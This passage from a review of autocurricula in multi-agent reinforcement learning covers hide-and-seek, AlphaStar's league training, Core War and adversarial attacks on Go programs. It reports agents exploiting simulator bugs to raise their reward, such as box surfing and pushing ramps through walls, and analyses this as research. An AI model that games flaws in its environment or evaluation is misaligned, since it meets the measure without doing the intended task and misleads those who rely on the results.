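The long wait before box surfing shows how hard it is to tell whether an autocurriculum has finished. Average reward is little help because one team's gain is the other's loss, so a flat curve may mean that both teams are improving at the same rate or that neither is improving. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's own account of the work, makes this point and adds that ratings against earlier versions show whether agents are getting stronger, but not whether they have learned anything new. The researchers could identify the stages because they also tracked how the agents moved and locked objects. That worked because they knew which objects to watch, and it would be much harder in a larger world.

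Joel Leibo, the manifesto's first author, told Quanta Magazine that hide-and-seek was another robust example of what his group had described. The stages support the claim that learners set each other new problems. They also seem to build on one another rather than form a strategy cycle, since the hiders still build forts at the end. Rosseau and colleagues go further, writing that each phase required increasingly sophisticated cooperation and tool use. This is less clear, because locking a ramp seems easier than building a fort.

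Baker and colleagues acknowledge that the range of strategies in their environment is "inherently bounded" and will probably not go beyond these six. Once the hiders have locked every box and ramp, the seekers have nothing left to use. They note that the physics simulation is easy to extend, and they found tool use in several variants of the game with other objects or objectives. But someone has to design each extension, which brings back the problem problem.

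### Scale and fragility

In the experiments on scale, agents with the default settings reached ramp locking after 132.3 million games and 34 hours of training, somewhat more than the 110 million games given in the description of the stages. At 240 steps per game, 132.3 million games is nearly 32 billion time steps. At the same speed, 458 million games would take about five days.

The result depended on the batch size, which is the amount of experience that the algorithm averages over before each update. The default was 64,000 samples. Halving it made little difference to the number of games the agents needed, though training took longer. OpenAI reports that with batches of 16,000 or 8,000, the agents did not reach the stage of locking the ramps in the number of games allotted. Small batches give noisier updates, so a rare success, such as a first climb into a fort, is easily lost. These runs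 may have been slow and not completely stuck, since box surfing appeared only after 270 million games without a new stage.

When Baker and colleagues randomised less of the environment, fewer stages appeared, and the agents sometimes settled on cruder strategies, such as hiders running away with a box as a shield. Changing how the locks worked, for instance by giving each agent its own lock instead of one shared by the team, could greatly increase the number of games the agents needed to learn. So the autocurriculum depended on people choosing a suitable environment and tools.

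In *SRL* (2023), Mei, Fu and colleagues reproduced the first four stages with a training system they had built at Tsinghua University, using the same environment, network and settings as OpenAI. None of the existing systems they tried could handle the experiment's batches of 320,000 time steps. With their own system, their agents learned to lock the ramps up to five times faster than OpenAI had reported, but OpenAI had not disclosed how much computing power it used, so the speeds are not directly comparable. In an arena twice the size, learning to lock the ramps took almost twice as long with the same computing power. The replication is not fully independent, because Yi Wu is an author of both papers. It also does not confirm box surfing, because the reported run ends with ramp locking.

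Other researchers have supplied part of the curriculum themselves. The method in *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (2023) restarts games from earlier positions where the agents can still learn quickly. In a simpler version of hide-and-seek, with one room, two hiders, one seeker, a box and a ramp, the agents went through all four of that game's stages with about half the experience that ordinary self-play needed. *Replication of Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) describes a smaller attempt in the Unity game engine, in which the hiders trained on four levels of difficulty that the researchers had set by hand. The first result suggests that the curriculum a learning opponent provides wastes experience if nobody controls where the games begin.

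### Comparison with curiosity

Baker and colleagues also compared hide-and-seek with curiosity rewards, a form of intrinsic motivation. In the simplest version, the system counts how often an agent has visited each state and rewards it for reaching rarely visited states. The designer has to decide what counts as a state. If the state includes only the positions of the boxes on the floor, an agent earns reward by moving boxes to new places. If it also includes rotations, velocities and the other agents, almost any movement produces a new state.

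When the state included only box positions, the curiosity-driven agents moved around and pushed the boxes a great deal. They moved the boxes much less as the researchers added more to the state. Random network distillation, a curiosity method designed for complicated observations, did only slightly better than counting when both used the full state. Even the agents that moved boxes did so without obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters. Baker and colleagues conclude that competition should work better than curiosity as environments grow, because curiosity requires a person to pick out the interesting parts of the world in advance and competition does not.

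This is a reasonable argument against counting states, but the hide-and-seek agents received some guidance too. Their reward made lines of sight important, and the designers filled their world with objects that block lines of sight, so it isn't surprising that their behaviour looks more meaningful to a human observer. The comparison also changes two things at once, because the curiosity agents had a different reward and no opponents. Training agents with the hide-and-seek reward against opponents that never improve would have isolated the effect of the autocurriculum more cleanly.

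### The transfer tests

Baker and colleagues built five tests to see whether the agents had learned anything useful outside the game. The tests use the same kinds of objects, observations and actions as hide-and-seek but have different goals. In four of them, the researchers continued training the hide-and-seek network on the new task and compared it with a network first trained through curiosity-driven exploration and one trained from scratch. In object counting, they kept the network fixed and trained only a small added part to predict the answer from the network's memory.

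| Test | Task | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order the agent has to discover, using ramps to get between rooms | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Construction from a blueprint | Put a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
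| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind a wall to the left or right, and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final score as starting from scratch, but slightly slower learning |

The advantages are small, and each comparison rests on only three training runs. The shelter result is the most surprising, because hiders had built shelters in hundreds of millions of games, yet this experience did not help them build one around a cylinder. OpenAI writes that the agents clearly can place objects precisely but cannot use this skill in another context after a small amount of further training.

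Baker and colleagues think the cause is that the network's skills are entangled. Its ability to move a box may be tied to the preparation phase, the arena's walls and the expectation of seekers, so that training cannot easily reuse the ability without the rest. A person who knows how to build a wall, by contrast, can build it anywhere. The researchers conjecture that the three successes came from reusing what the network had learned about representing its surroundings, and that doing better on the other two tasks would have required reusing a skill.

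The researchers also tested copies of the agents saved at each of the six stages. Performance on the navigation tests improved over the stages, which suggests better memory. Performance on the construction tests had no clear relation to the stage. The agents therefore became more skilled at handling boxes within the game without becoming quicker to learn other tasks with boxes.

By the standard for transfer set out in the background section, these tests are fairly easy. The agents had already met the objects and knew how to move, grab and lock, so only the goal was new, yet they gained little. Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, told Quanta Magazine that a pivotal question about such projects is still open: whether they imitate the way evolution adapts an animal to one niche, or the way humans and other animals solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer results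 point to adaptation to one niche. Igor Mordatch, who worked on the experiment, said it was not clear that the agents organise their knowledge as people do. The researchers hoped that more diverse environments would produce skills that transfer better, an idea that DeepMind later tested in its XLand project by training agents across many games.

### Teamwork

The hiders learned to work together without any reward for helping a teammate. In the later stages they often divided the work in the preparation phase, each fetching its own box for the shelter. Teams of two locked on average 25% more boxes than a hider on its own, and teams of three locked 36% more. Previous work had often needed more complicated methods to produce cooperation, such as extra rewards for individual contributions. These hiders learned it with a shared team reward and a critic that was given information about the whole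 arena.

The percentages are weak evidence of good coordination, however, because three hiders might lock more boxes than one even if they ignored each other. If a lone hider locks 4 boxes, a team of three would lock about 5.4, or 1.8 each. The number of locked boxes can also underestimate how well a team cooperates, since a fort may need only a few. The fact that each hider fetches a different box is better evidence, since hiders who didn't coordinate would sometimes go for the same one.

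The hiders cooperate under very favourable conditions. Every hider runs the same network as its teammates and gets the same reward, so it never has to learn a stranger's habits and gains nothing by letting its team down. The experiment shows that competition between groups can teach a division of labour within them, but it provides no evidence about cooperation between strangers or between agents with a reason to cheat.

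### Exploiting the physics

The agents also learned to exploit errors in the simulation. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems, uses hide-and-seek as its first example of agents exploiting a weakness in their environment. In an early version, the play area had no boundary, and hiders learned to pick up a wall and run backwards forever, holding it between themselves and the seekers. The hide-and-seek researchers added walls around the arena and the penalty for leaving it.

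After that the agents found other errors. Hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at the right angle, so that it went through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Seekers learned to run at a wall with a ramp at the right angle and launch themselves into the air, according to OpenAI's descriptions, reproduced by Packt Hub in 2019. Box surfing also relies on an error, because no one standing on a box can drag it along without touching the ground.

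Baker and colleagues were surprised by box surfing and count it among the six stages of the autocurriculum, but they also list it with the small inaccuracies that agents exploited. If it is a bug, the last two stages depend on a design mistake, since the hiders learned to lock the boxes only because the seekers could ride them. The agents cannot distinguish an ingenious use of a ramp from an error in the simulation, because both raise the reward in the same way. Competition makes this worse, as each team gains from any flaw that its opponents have not yet learned to counter. Some of the skills that the autocurriculum produces therefore work only in the simulation, which limits their value for general intelligence.

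These behaviours exploit the simulator more than they exploit the other team. The seekers did learn to find gaps in the hiders' defences, and every point they gained came at the hiders' expense, but the rules require this. The game leaves little room for other exploitative skills, because agents cannot make promises or threats, or send messages that might deceive. Hide-and-seek cannot show how the agents would treat a party they could also have bargained with.

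### Hide-and-seek with pretrained agents

In *AgentGarten* (2026), the research group MirroS returned to the game with agents that already had broad knowledge. One hider and one seeker, both run by a pretrained foundation model, play in a similar physics environment. The hider prepares the arena, and then the seeker takes its turn. Each sees only images from its own viewpoint and acts by writing short Python programs. The model's weights stay fixed, but after every round of five games, each side reviews its own programs and images, works out what went wrong, and adds notes to a "playbook" that it can consult in the next round.

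The hiders were building shelters out of panels by the fourth round, after at most 20 games. The seekers were using a ramp to get over walls by the tenth, after at most 50 games. In one game a seeker jumped and fell short, moved the ramp closer to the wall, and tried again. The 2019 agents had needed about 25 million games to learn to build shelters and 100 million to learn to use ramps.

MirroS warns against treating these figures as an efficiency ratio, because the 2019 agents started from random behaviour while the new ones already knew what ramps and walls are for. The OpenAI experiment was also widely publicised, so a model trained on web text may well have been trained on descriptions of hiders who build forts and seekers who climb in with ramps. The strategies may have come from this training data, and the model may have learned mainly how to carry them out through practice.

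The newer agents also improved without an opponent. MirroS used the same rounds of practice and note-taking in four other non-competitive worlds. Two cars that had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge took 71 seconds in the first round and 41 in the fourth. An agent moving rocks with a wheel loader scored 30 out of 100 in the first round, 0 in the second, and 90.9 in the fourth. Each score comes from a single attempt, so some of the change may be luck. But if an agent can get better at moving rocks just by reviewing its own failures, the faster progress in hide-and-seek may come more from prior knowledge and written notes than from competing against a rival who adapts.

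## StarCraft II: training against a league of opponents

In hide-and-seek, each new strategy mostly built on the ones before it. In many other competitive games, an agent can beat every new opponent and still end up back at its original strategy.

### Answering the latest opponent or all of them

In one version of rock-paper-scissors, a win with rock is worth 2 points, any other win is worth 1, and the loser loses the same amount. If a learner starts with rock and always trains against its own latest version, it moves to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, because each is the best response to the one before. Its fourth version is therefore identical to its first. Each version always beats the previous one, so a researcher who compared only neighbouring versions would see constant progress.

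In fictitious self-play, the learner looks for the best response to the average of all its past versions. It again starts with rock and answers with paper. The average is now half rock and half paper, and paper is still the best choice because it beats one and draws with the other. Scissors become equally good after a second paper. If the learner switches whenever another choice is as good as its current one, its first eight versions are rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock. It still cycles through the three choices, but it no longer spends the same time on each.

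| Versions so far | Rock, paper, scissors when answering the latest | Rock, paper, scissors when answering the average |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6, 5, 5 | 5, 7, 4 |
| 80 | 27, 27, 26 | 21, 39, 20 |
| 800 | 267, 267, 266 | 201, 399, 200 |

The equilibrium of this game is to play paper half the time and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. The second learner's average approaches this mix, and after 80 versions even the best opponent could win only 1/80 of a point per game against it. The first learner's average stays at about a third each, and an opponent who always plays rock would win about a third of a point per game against it. But the second learner's latest version, unlike its average, always makes the same choice, so anyone who knows that choice can beat it.

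### AlphaStar and the choice of opponents

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, put up buildings and train armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. A game takes about ten minutes. The players see only the parts of the map near their own units, so they must scout to learn what the opponent is doing. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings.

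*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game, in detail. AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. The game also has many strategy cycles. DeepMind's own account of the project, *AlphaStar* (2019), compares three Protoss units to rock, paper and scissors because each has strengths and weaknesses against the others.

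Two-player StarCraft II is zero-sum, so no opponent could exploit an equilibrium policy, and fictitious self-play should in theory approach one. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. One reason is that an agent that samples its past opponents evenly spends many games on players it already beats almost every time. It can also ignore a strong counter-strategy because that strategy rarely comes up in training.

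AlphaStar therefore uses prioritised fictitious self-play, which chooses difficult opponents more often. If x is the learner's win rate against an opponent, the chance of playing that opponent next is

f(x) ÷ (the sum of f over all available opponents), with f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ

The exponent p sets how strongly the rule favours difficult opponents. Vinyals and colleagues do not give its value in their description of the method, but DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source library that reimplements the league, uses p = 2. Suppose the learner beats three opponents in 90%, 50% and 20% of games. With p = 2 the weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90.

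| Learner's win rate | Even sampling | p = 1 | p = 2 | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 7% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 36% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 57% | 71% | 32% |

The last column is an alternative that favours opponents of about the learner's own strength. It is for learners that would otherwise lose nearly all their games and learn little from them.

The weighting also changes which policies training favours. Suppose one policy wins 90%, 90% and 20% of its games against three opponents, and another wins 60% against each. Sampling the opponents equally favours the first, which averages 67%. But a human who discovered the third opponent's strategy could use it in every game. Sampling difficult opponents more often pushes the learner towards the second policy, whose lowest win rate is 60% rather than 20%.

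### Main agents and exploiters

AlphaStar's league trains twelve agents. From time to time, the system saves a frozen copy of one of them, called a player, which stays in the league as a possible opponent. All twelve agents start from the same kind of policy, which DeepMind had trained to imitate human play. They differ in whom they play, when their copies join the league, and whether they return to the imitation policy afterwards.

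| Agent | Opponents | When a copy joins the league | Return to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent (three, one per race) | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter (three) | Current main agents, or often their earlier versions if it wins less than 20% of its games | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time |
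| League exploiter (six) | All past players | On beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | 25% of the time |

The main agents are the ones DeepMind wanted to use, and they have to beat every opponent. A main exploiter only has to find a weakness in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no player in the league can handle. Exploiters can themselves be easy to beat, because their purpose is to challenge the main agents. Resetting exploiters to the imitation policy keeps them from all settling on the same approach.

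DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help a player practise by exposing flaws in their game. An exploiter just tries to win, though, while such a friend gives up the chance to play their own best game. The main agents benefit because the designers add copies of the exploiter to the opponents these agents face.

The league also has a ratchet that preserves useful innovations, which the 2019 manifesto described as essential. A main agent that forgets how to beat an old player will face that player again, and more often the worse it does. DeepMind had to build this ratchet by choosing the opponent shares, the thresholds and the rules for resetting, whereas hide-and-seek did not need a separately built one.

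### Strength against human players

Training ran for 44 days and produced almost 900 players. DeepMind then entered the main agents on Battle.net, the game's official online service, under anonymous accounts. It limited them to 22 actions in any five seconds and gave them a camera view like a human player's. The final agents played 30 games with each race and won 25 as Protoss, 18 as Terran and 18 as Zerg. They were rated above 99.8% of ranked players and reached Grandmaster, the highest league, with all three races.

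That is a strong result against people playing AlphaStar for the first time. Vinyals and colleagues point out that the test did not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had lost five games to a preliminary version, said he could still spot some of AlphaStar's weaknesses.

### Taking the system apart

DeepMind also trained reduced versions of AlphaStar to see which parts mattered. These ran on one map, with Protoss against Protoss, for 10 billion steps, or a little over two days at the processing speed Vinyals and colleagues report. DeepMind rated the results with Elo scores, where the gap between two players' scores predicts how often the higher-rated player wins. A program that never acts scores 0.

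In one comparison, Vinyals and colleagues changed only the opponents that the main agents trained against. As well as the rating, they measured forgetting by taking the agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions and averaging it over training.

| Training opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, sampled evenly | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, difficult ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
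| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest version, half difficult past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play was rated almost as highly as the mixture, but its lowest win rate against earlier versions averaged below half, so at least one of them typically beat it more often than not. Sampling past versions evenly produced an agent that forgot little but was much weaker. The mixture learned as quickly as self-play but avoided the forgetting.

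Adding exploiters helped further. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540, adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. By Vinyals and colleagues' rating formula, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about three games in four. They also compared whole leagues by letting each side choose the best mixture of its players against the other. On this measure of exploitability, the league with only main agents scored 6%, the league with main exploiters 35%, and the league with both kinds of exploiter 62%.

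Human data mattered far more than exploiters.

| Use of human games | Rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, plus a penalty for departing from human play | 1,400 |
| The same, plus rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

The game's built-in "very easy" opponent scores 418 on this scale, so an agent trained without human games was weaker than the opponent meant for beginners. Longer training might have improved it, but DeepMind doubts that a league would have been enough, writing that without prior knowledge there would be "almost no chance" of successful strategies.

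Vinyals and colleagues illustrate the difficulty of discovering new strategies with the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. To benefit from aircraft, it has to construct the right buildings, train the aircraft and control them well, in a precise sequence over thousands of steps. Clumsy attempts make it lose more often, so reinforcement learning discourages them. By comparison, a seeker facing a fort in hide-and-seek only had to learn to push a ramp against a wall. Stronger opponents can make a new strategy worth learning, but the agent still has to discover it by chance.

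DeepMind therefore trained the first policy on 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22%. This imitation policy was better than 84% of ranked human players before it had played against other agents. During the league, a penalty kept the agents' play close to human play, and main agents often earned extra reward for following a build order, the first 20 units and buildings a human player had made in a recorded game. Without these measures, reinforcement learning gained only 84 points over imitation.

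### What the league says about autocurricula

Some of the evidence supports the 2019 proposal. The main agents' mix of units kept changing during training. When the researchers calculated the equilibrium mixture of all the players in the league at each point in time, it consisted mostly of recent players. One main agent, for instance, joined the mixture on day 20 and had dropped out by day 25, when newer agents dominated it. The main agents also beat a growing share of 17 test opponents that DeepMind had trained separately to follow particular strategies, such as an early attack with cannons.

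The strategy cycles persisted in the league. It contained about 3 million loops of three players that included at least one exploiter, with each player beating the next at least 70% of the time. Only about 200 loops consisted of main agents alone. The gap exists partly because nine of the twelve training agents were exploiters, but recent main agents also beat older ones consistently. So the main agents made real progress even though the game has cycles.

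It is doubtful how much of this progress can be credited to a self-made curriculum. The manifesto's hope was that learners would replace the people who design tasks. The learners produced opponents that nobody had designed, but people supplied the rules for matching them and a very large record of human games. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that imitation works only where many human demonstrations exist, and that they needed knowledge of StarCraft to decide which features of a human strategy to reward.

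There is also no evidence of transfer. Each race has its own network. When the game's publisher changed the set of maps shortly before the test, DeepMind did not retrain AlphaStar and played only on the four maps that remained from training. When Vinyals and colleagues discuss generality, they mean that other researchers could use the same methods on other problems. They did not test whether the trained agents had learned anything useful outside the game. Because the game is zero-sum, the agents also cannot learn to cooperate by playing it.

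### Leagues with less computing power

Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020) at the Chinese company Tencent tried to reproduce AlphaStar's league in *TStarBot-X*. They trained only a Zerg agent, and their system generated games at 1/73 of DeepMind's speed. With a league set up like AlphaStar's, the main agent improved, but in several repetitions it settled on one of two early attacks within a few days. The whole league used only a narrow range of units.

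Han and colleagues widened the range of strategies by hand. They divided the human games by strategy or unit type, trained a separate imitation policy on each group, and started new kinds of exploiters from these policies. They also wrote rules to teach the main agent basic facts that a person learns from the game's instructions but an agent needs an enormous number of games to work out. For example, one unit is strong against a certain aircraft, but a player can train it only after constructing two other buildings. After 57 days the improved agent beat two players from the Master league 11–0 and 13–0, and two Grandmasters 7–0 and 4–1.

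The autocurriculum therefore also depended on computing power, much as it did in hide-and-seek, where runs with small batches got stuck. With less computing power, the variety that the league was supposed to produce had to come from human games and hand-written rules.

### Exploiters that aim at something

AlphaStar's main exploiters became less successful as training went on. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, suggest instead that the exploiters lost their ability to find weaknesses, because searching the whole space of strategies gets harder as the opponent improves. They note that Grandmasters easily beat AlphaStar in some published games with uncommon strategies such as the "cannon rush", which involves building cannons close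 to the opponent's base. Their explanation fits these losses better, since a robust agent should not lose easily to an attack that strong human players already know. Go programs that beat every human have turned out to have similar weaknesses.

Huang and colleagues, also at Tencent, built ROA-Star, a system that gives each exploiter a particular human strategy to pursue. They added two types of exploiter. One starts from a copy of the main agent and refines the details of a strategy that the main agent already wins with. The other starts from the imitation policy and takes a strategy that the main agent carries out badly, so it explores directions that the league has neglected.

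The second type needed a new reward. AlphaStar's reward was based on how far the agent's list of buildings and units differed from the target list, so agents could score well by making the common items and skipping the critical ones. ROA-Star's exploiters earn reward only up to the first item they get wrong, and are then guided towards the correct one.

The main agent also learned to predict what its opponent was doing out of sight and earned a reward when scouting improved the prediction. Against an opponent that always used a particular Stalker strategy, this raised the win rate from 22% to 52%.

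Huang and colleagues compared ROA-Star with their own reimplementation of AlphaStar after training both for ten days with the same resources. They tested each main agent against every player from both leagues. ROA-Star won 84.1% of its games on average, and the reimplementation won 70.2%. Against their most difficult opponents, ROA-Star won 44% of its games and the reimplementation won 1%. An agent with a good average win rate can therefore still lose almost every game to one opponent. DeepMind used more computing power and trained for longer, so the original AlphaStar may have been less vulnerable to particular opponents than the reimplementation.

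After 50 days, three leading professionals played 20 games each against ROA-Star and were encouraged to look for weaknesses. AlphaStar's test did not include this kind of repeated play. The results were 10–10, 12–8 and 10–10. Huang and colleagues correctly conclude that the players had not found a strategy that beat ROA-Star continually, but its win rate fell as the players learned. It won a best-of-five match against each of them. If those were the first five games, it won at most 7 of the remaining 15 against each of the two players who finished level. Twenty games are too few to know where the decline would have stopped.

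League training can also teach an agent to exploit its opponents' weaknesses. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) describes a poker agent that trains against a league of strong opponents, deliberately flawed players and its own past versions. It keeps a record of earlier hands so that it can adapt to its current opponent and win more from a weak player than equilibrium play would. In StarCraft, by contrast, the exploiters find weaknesses so that the main agent can fix them.

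### Programs that evolve against their ancestors

A growing history of opponents also helps in Core War, a 1984 programming game used in *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026). Players write short programs called warriors, which share the memory of a simulated computer and can overwrite each other's code. The goal is to make rival warriors crash while keeping one's own running.

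A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote the warriors and proposed changes to them. An evolutionary search kept the changes that worked, along with a variety of designs so that it would not get stuck on one. In each round, the search looked for a warrior that did well in a shared battle with the champions of all earlier rounds. Battles award points over time, and the warriors still running share them equally. If two warriors fight and one crashes halfway through, the survivor ends with 1.5 points and the other with 0.5.

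Kumar and colleagues first ran a single round of the search separately against each of 294 warriors written by people. For 96.3% of these warriors, at least one evolved program won or drew. But each evolved program won or drew against only 27.9% of them on average, so most were specialists.

Kumar and colleagues then ran 96 searches over many rounds and tested the champions on 317 human-designed warriors. As the rounds went on, the average champion could beat or tie more of them, and one of the best beat 80% outright. They also varied how many past champions each new warrior had to face. Facing ten instead of one reduced the number of three-way strategy cycles by 77%. This agrees with DeepMind's finding about forgetting, though Kumar and colleagues used a different learning method and no imitation of expert games.

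The evolved programs had not faced the human warriors before, so this tests generality, but only in the weaker sense of new opponents in the same game. Part of the improvement may also come from extra searching, because each round starts from the earlier champions. A search of the same total length against a fixed opponent would show how much the changing opponents add.

Warriors from separate searches also behaved more and more alike, though their code stayed as varied as before. Within each search, behaviour changed less with each round. Kumar and colleagues had expected some slowing, because the newest champion is one of two opponents in the second round but one of ten in the tenth, so each addition changes the problem less. They had not expected separate searches to converge, although this effect is weak and appears only across many runs.

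Core War's language can express any computation, so the game could in principle support an endless arms race. The searches instead moved towards one robust way of playing, as an equilibrium-seeking method should in a zero-sum game. Remembering every past opponent protects an agent against cycling through the same strategies, but also gives it fewer new problems to solve.

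## Go: superhuman programs beaten by weak opponents

Unlike AlphaStar, which needed human games and a league of specialists, the best Go programs learn from self-play alone. This makes them a purer test of what an agent can learn from its own copies. They are far stronger than any human player. But in 2022, researchers trained an opponent that beat one of the strongest programs in almost every game, even though that opponent loses to beginners.

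### How the programs learn

AlphaZero, a successor to DeepMind's AlphaGo, begins with random moves and knows only the rules. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that it reached a superhuman level in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) within 24 hours. Its neural network takes a position and gives each possible move a probability, along with an estimate of who will win. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search uses these outputs to look ahead. It explores possible continuations one position at a time, and each time it passes through a position it follows the move with the highest value of

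V + α · P · √(N − 1) ÷ (1 + n)

Here V is the average estimate of the positions explored after that move, P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to the current position, n is the number of visits to the move, and α is a constant. The first term favours moves with high estimates. The second favours moves with few visits, but less strongly if the network gives them a low probability. On the opponent's turns, the search uses the same network from the opponent's side. After the search, the program usually plays the move it has visited most.

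After each game of self-play, the training algorithm adjusts the network's move probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates of the outcome towards the actual result. A better network improves the search, which then produces better training examples for the network.

KataGo, an open-source program, uses the same approach. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes improvements that cut the computation needed by a factor of 50. KataGo surpassed ELF OpenGo, a strong earlier program, after training for 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, and volunteers have since contributed much more training.

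The method works for several games, but each network has to learn its game from the beginning. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

### Why KataGo should have been hard to exploit

Go, like chess, is a two-player zero-sum game with no hidden information, so idealised self-play should converge to an equilibrium policy that no opponent can exploit. Self-play should also expose and correct any weakness that is easy to find, because a copy that finds it wins and the other copy learns to defend against it. Earlier research had suggested that strategy cycles become rarer in games like Go as players improve. An opponent also has few ways to interfere, since it can only place a stone or pass.

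Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose to test KataGo because they reasoned that if even it had a serious weakness, many other systems probably did too.

### Training against a frozen opponent

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary program only in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because its purpose was to beat KataGo, not to imitate it. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The researchers could therefore run that network on any position, but they did not use its weights.

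The adversary trained first against early, weak versions of KataGo, then against later ones, and finally against the strongest version with increasing amounts of search. Unlike AlphaStar's main agents, which trained against their exploiters, KataGo did not learn from its defeats.

A game of Go ends when both players pass in a row. The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead on points under the computer rules KataGo had trained on. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early. The adversary lost every game against this version, so they trained a new adversary.

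The second adversary used a "cyclic attack". In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The adversary builds a small group and lets KataGo surround it with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could often save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before.

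The results below are for KataGo without the extra rule about passing. A visit is one step of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 visits per move.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Even with a billion visits per position, KataGo still chose a losing move in all five tested positions where it had originally made its losing mistake.

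### A weak player that beats a strong one

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary. The adversary also played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS, an online Go server, which ranked it at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It still searched for moves as if its human opponents would reply like KataGo, which may have handicapped it, though Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

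The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary, so strategies form a cycle even at a very high level of play. A rating based only on KataGo's games against strong players would not reveal this weakness.

People can use the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. He is one level below the top amateur ranking, according to Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick*. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program that was then the strongest available on KGS. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. The adversary also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never trained against.

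### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the updated KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, using a slightly different form of the same attack.

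Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two other defences. The table gives the win rates of the new adversaries they trained. The last column compares the total computation used to train each adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, with the computation used to train the defended program.

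| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attack's win rate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| More such positions, May 2024 | Larger cyclic shape | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| The same | The same | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
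| The same | Separately trained cyclic attack | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Different kind of network | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones. A rule against repeating an earlier board position then prevents KataGo from recapturing, so a group of the opponent's stones that had seemed lost survives. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its network receives a list of the moves the rule forbids.

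After KataGo's developers added positions from the first two attacks in the table to its training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the adversary with the larger cyclic shape, and it beat the updated program in most games.

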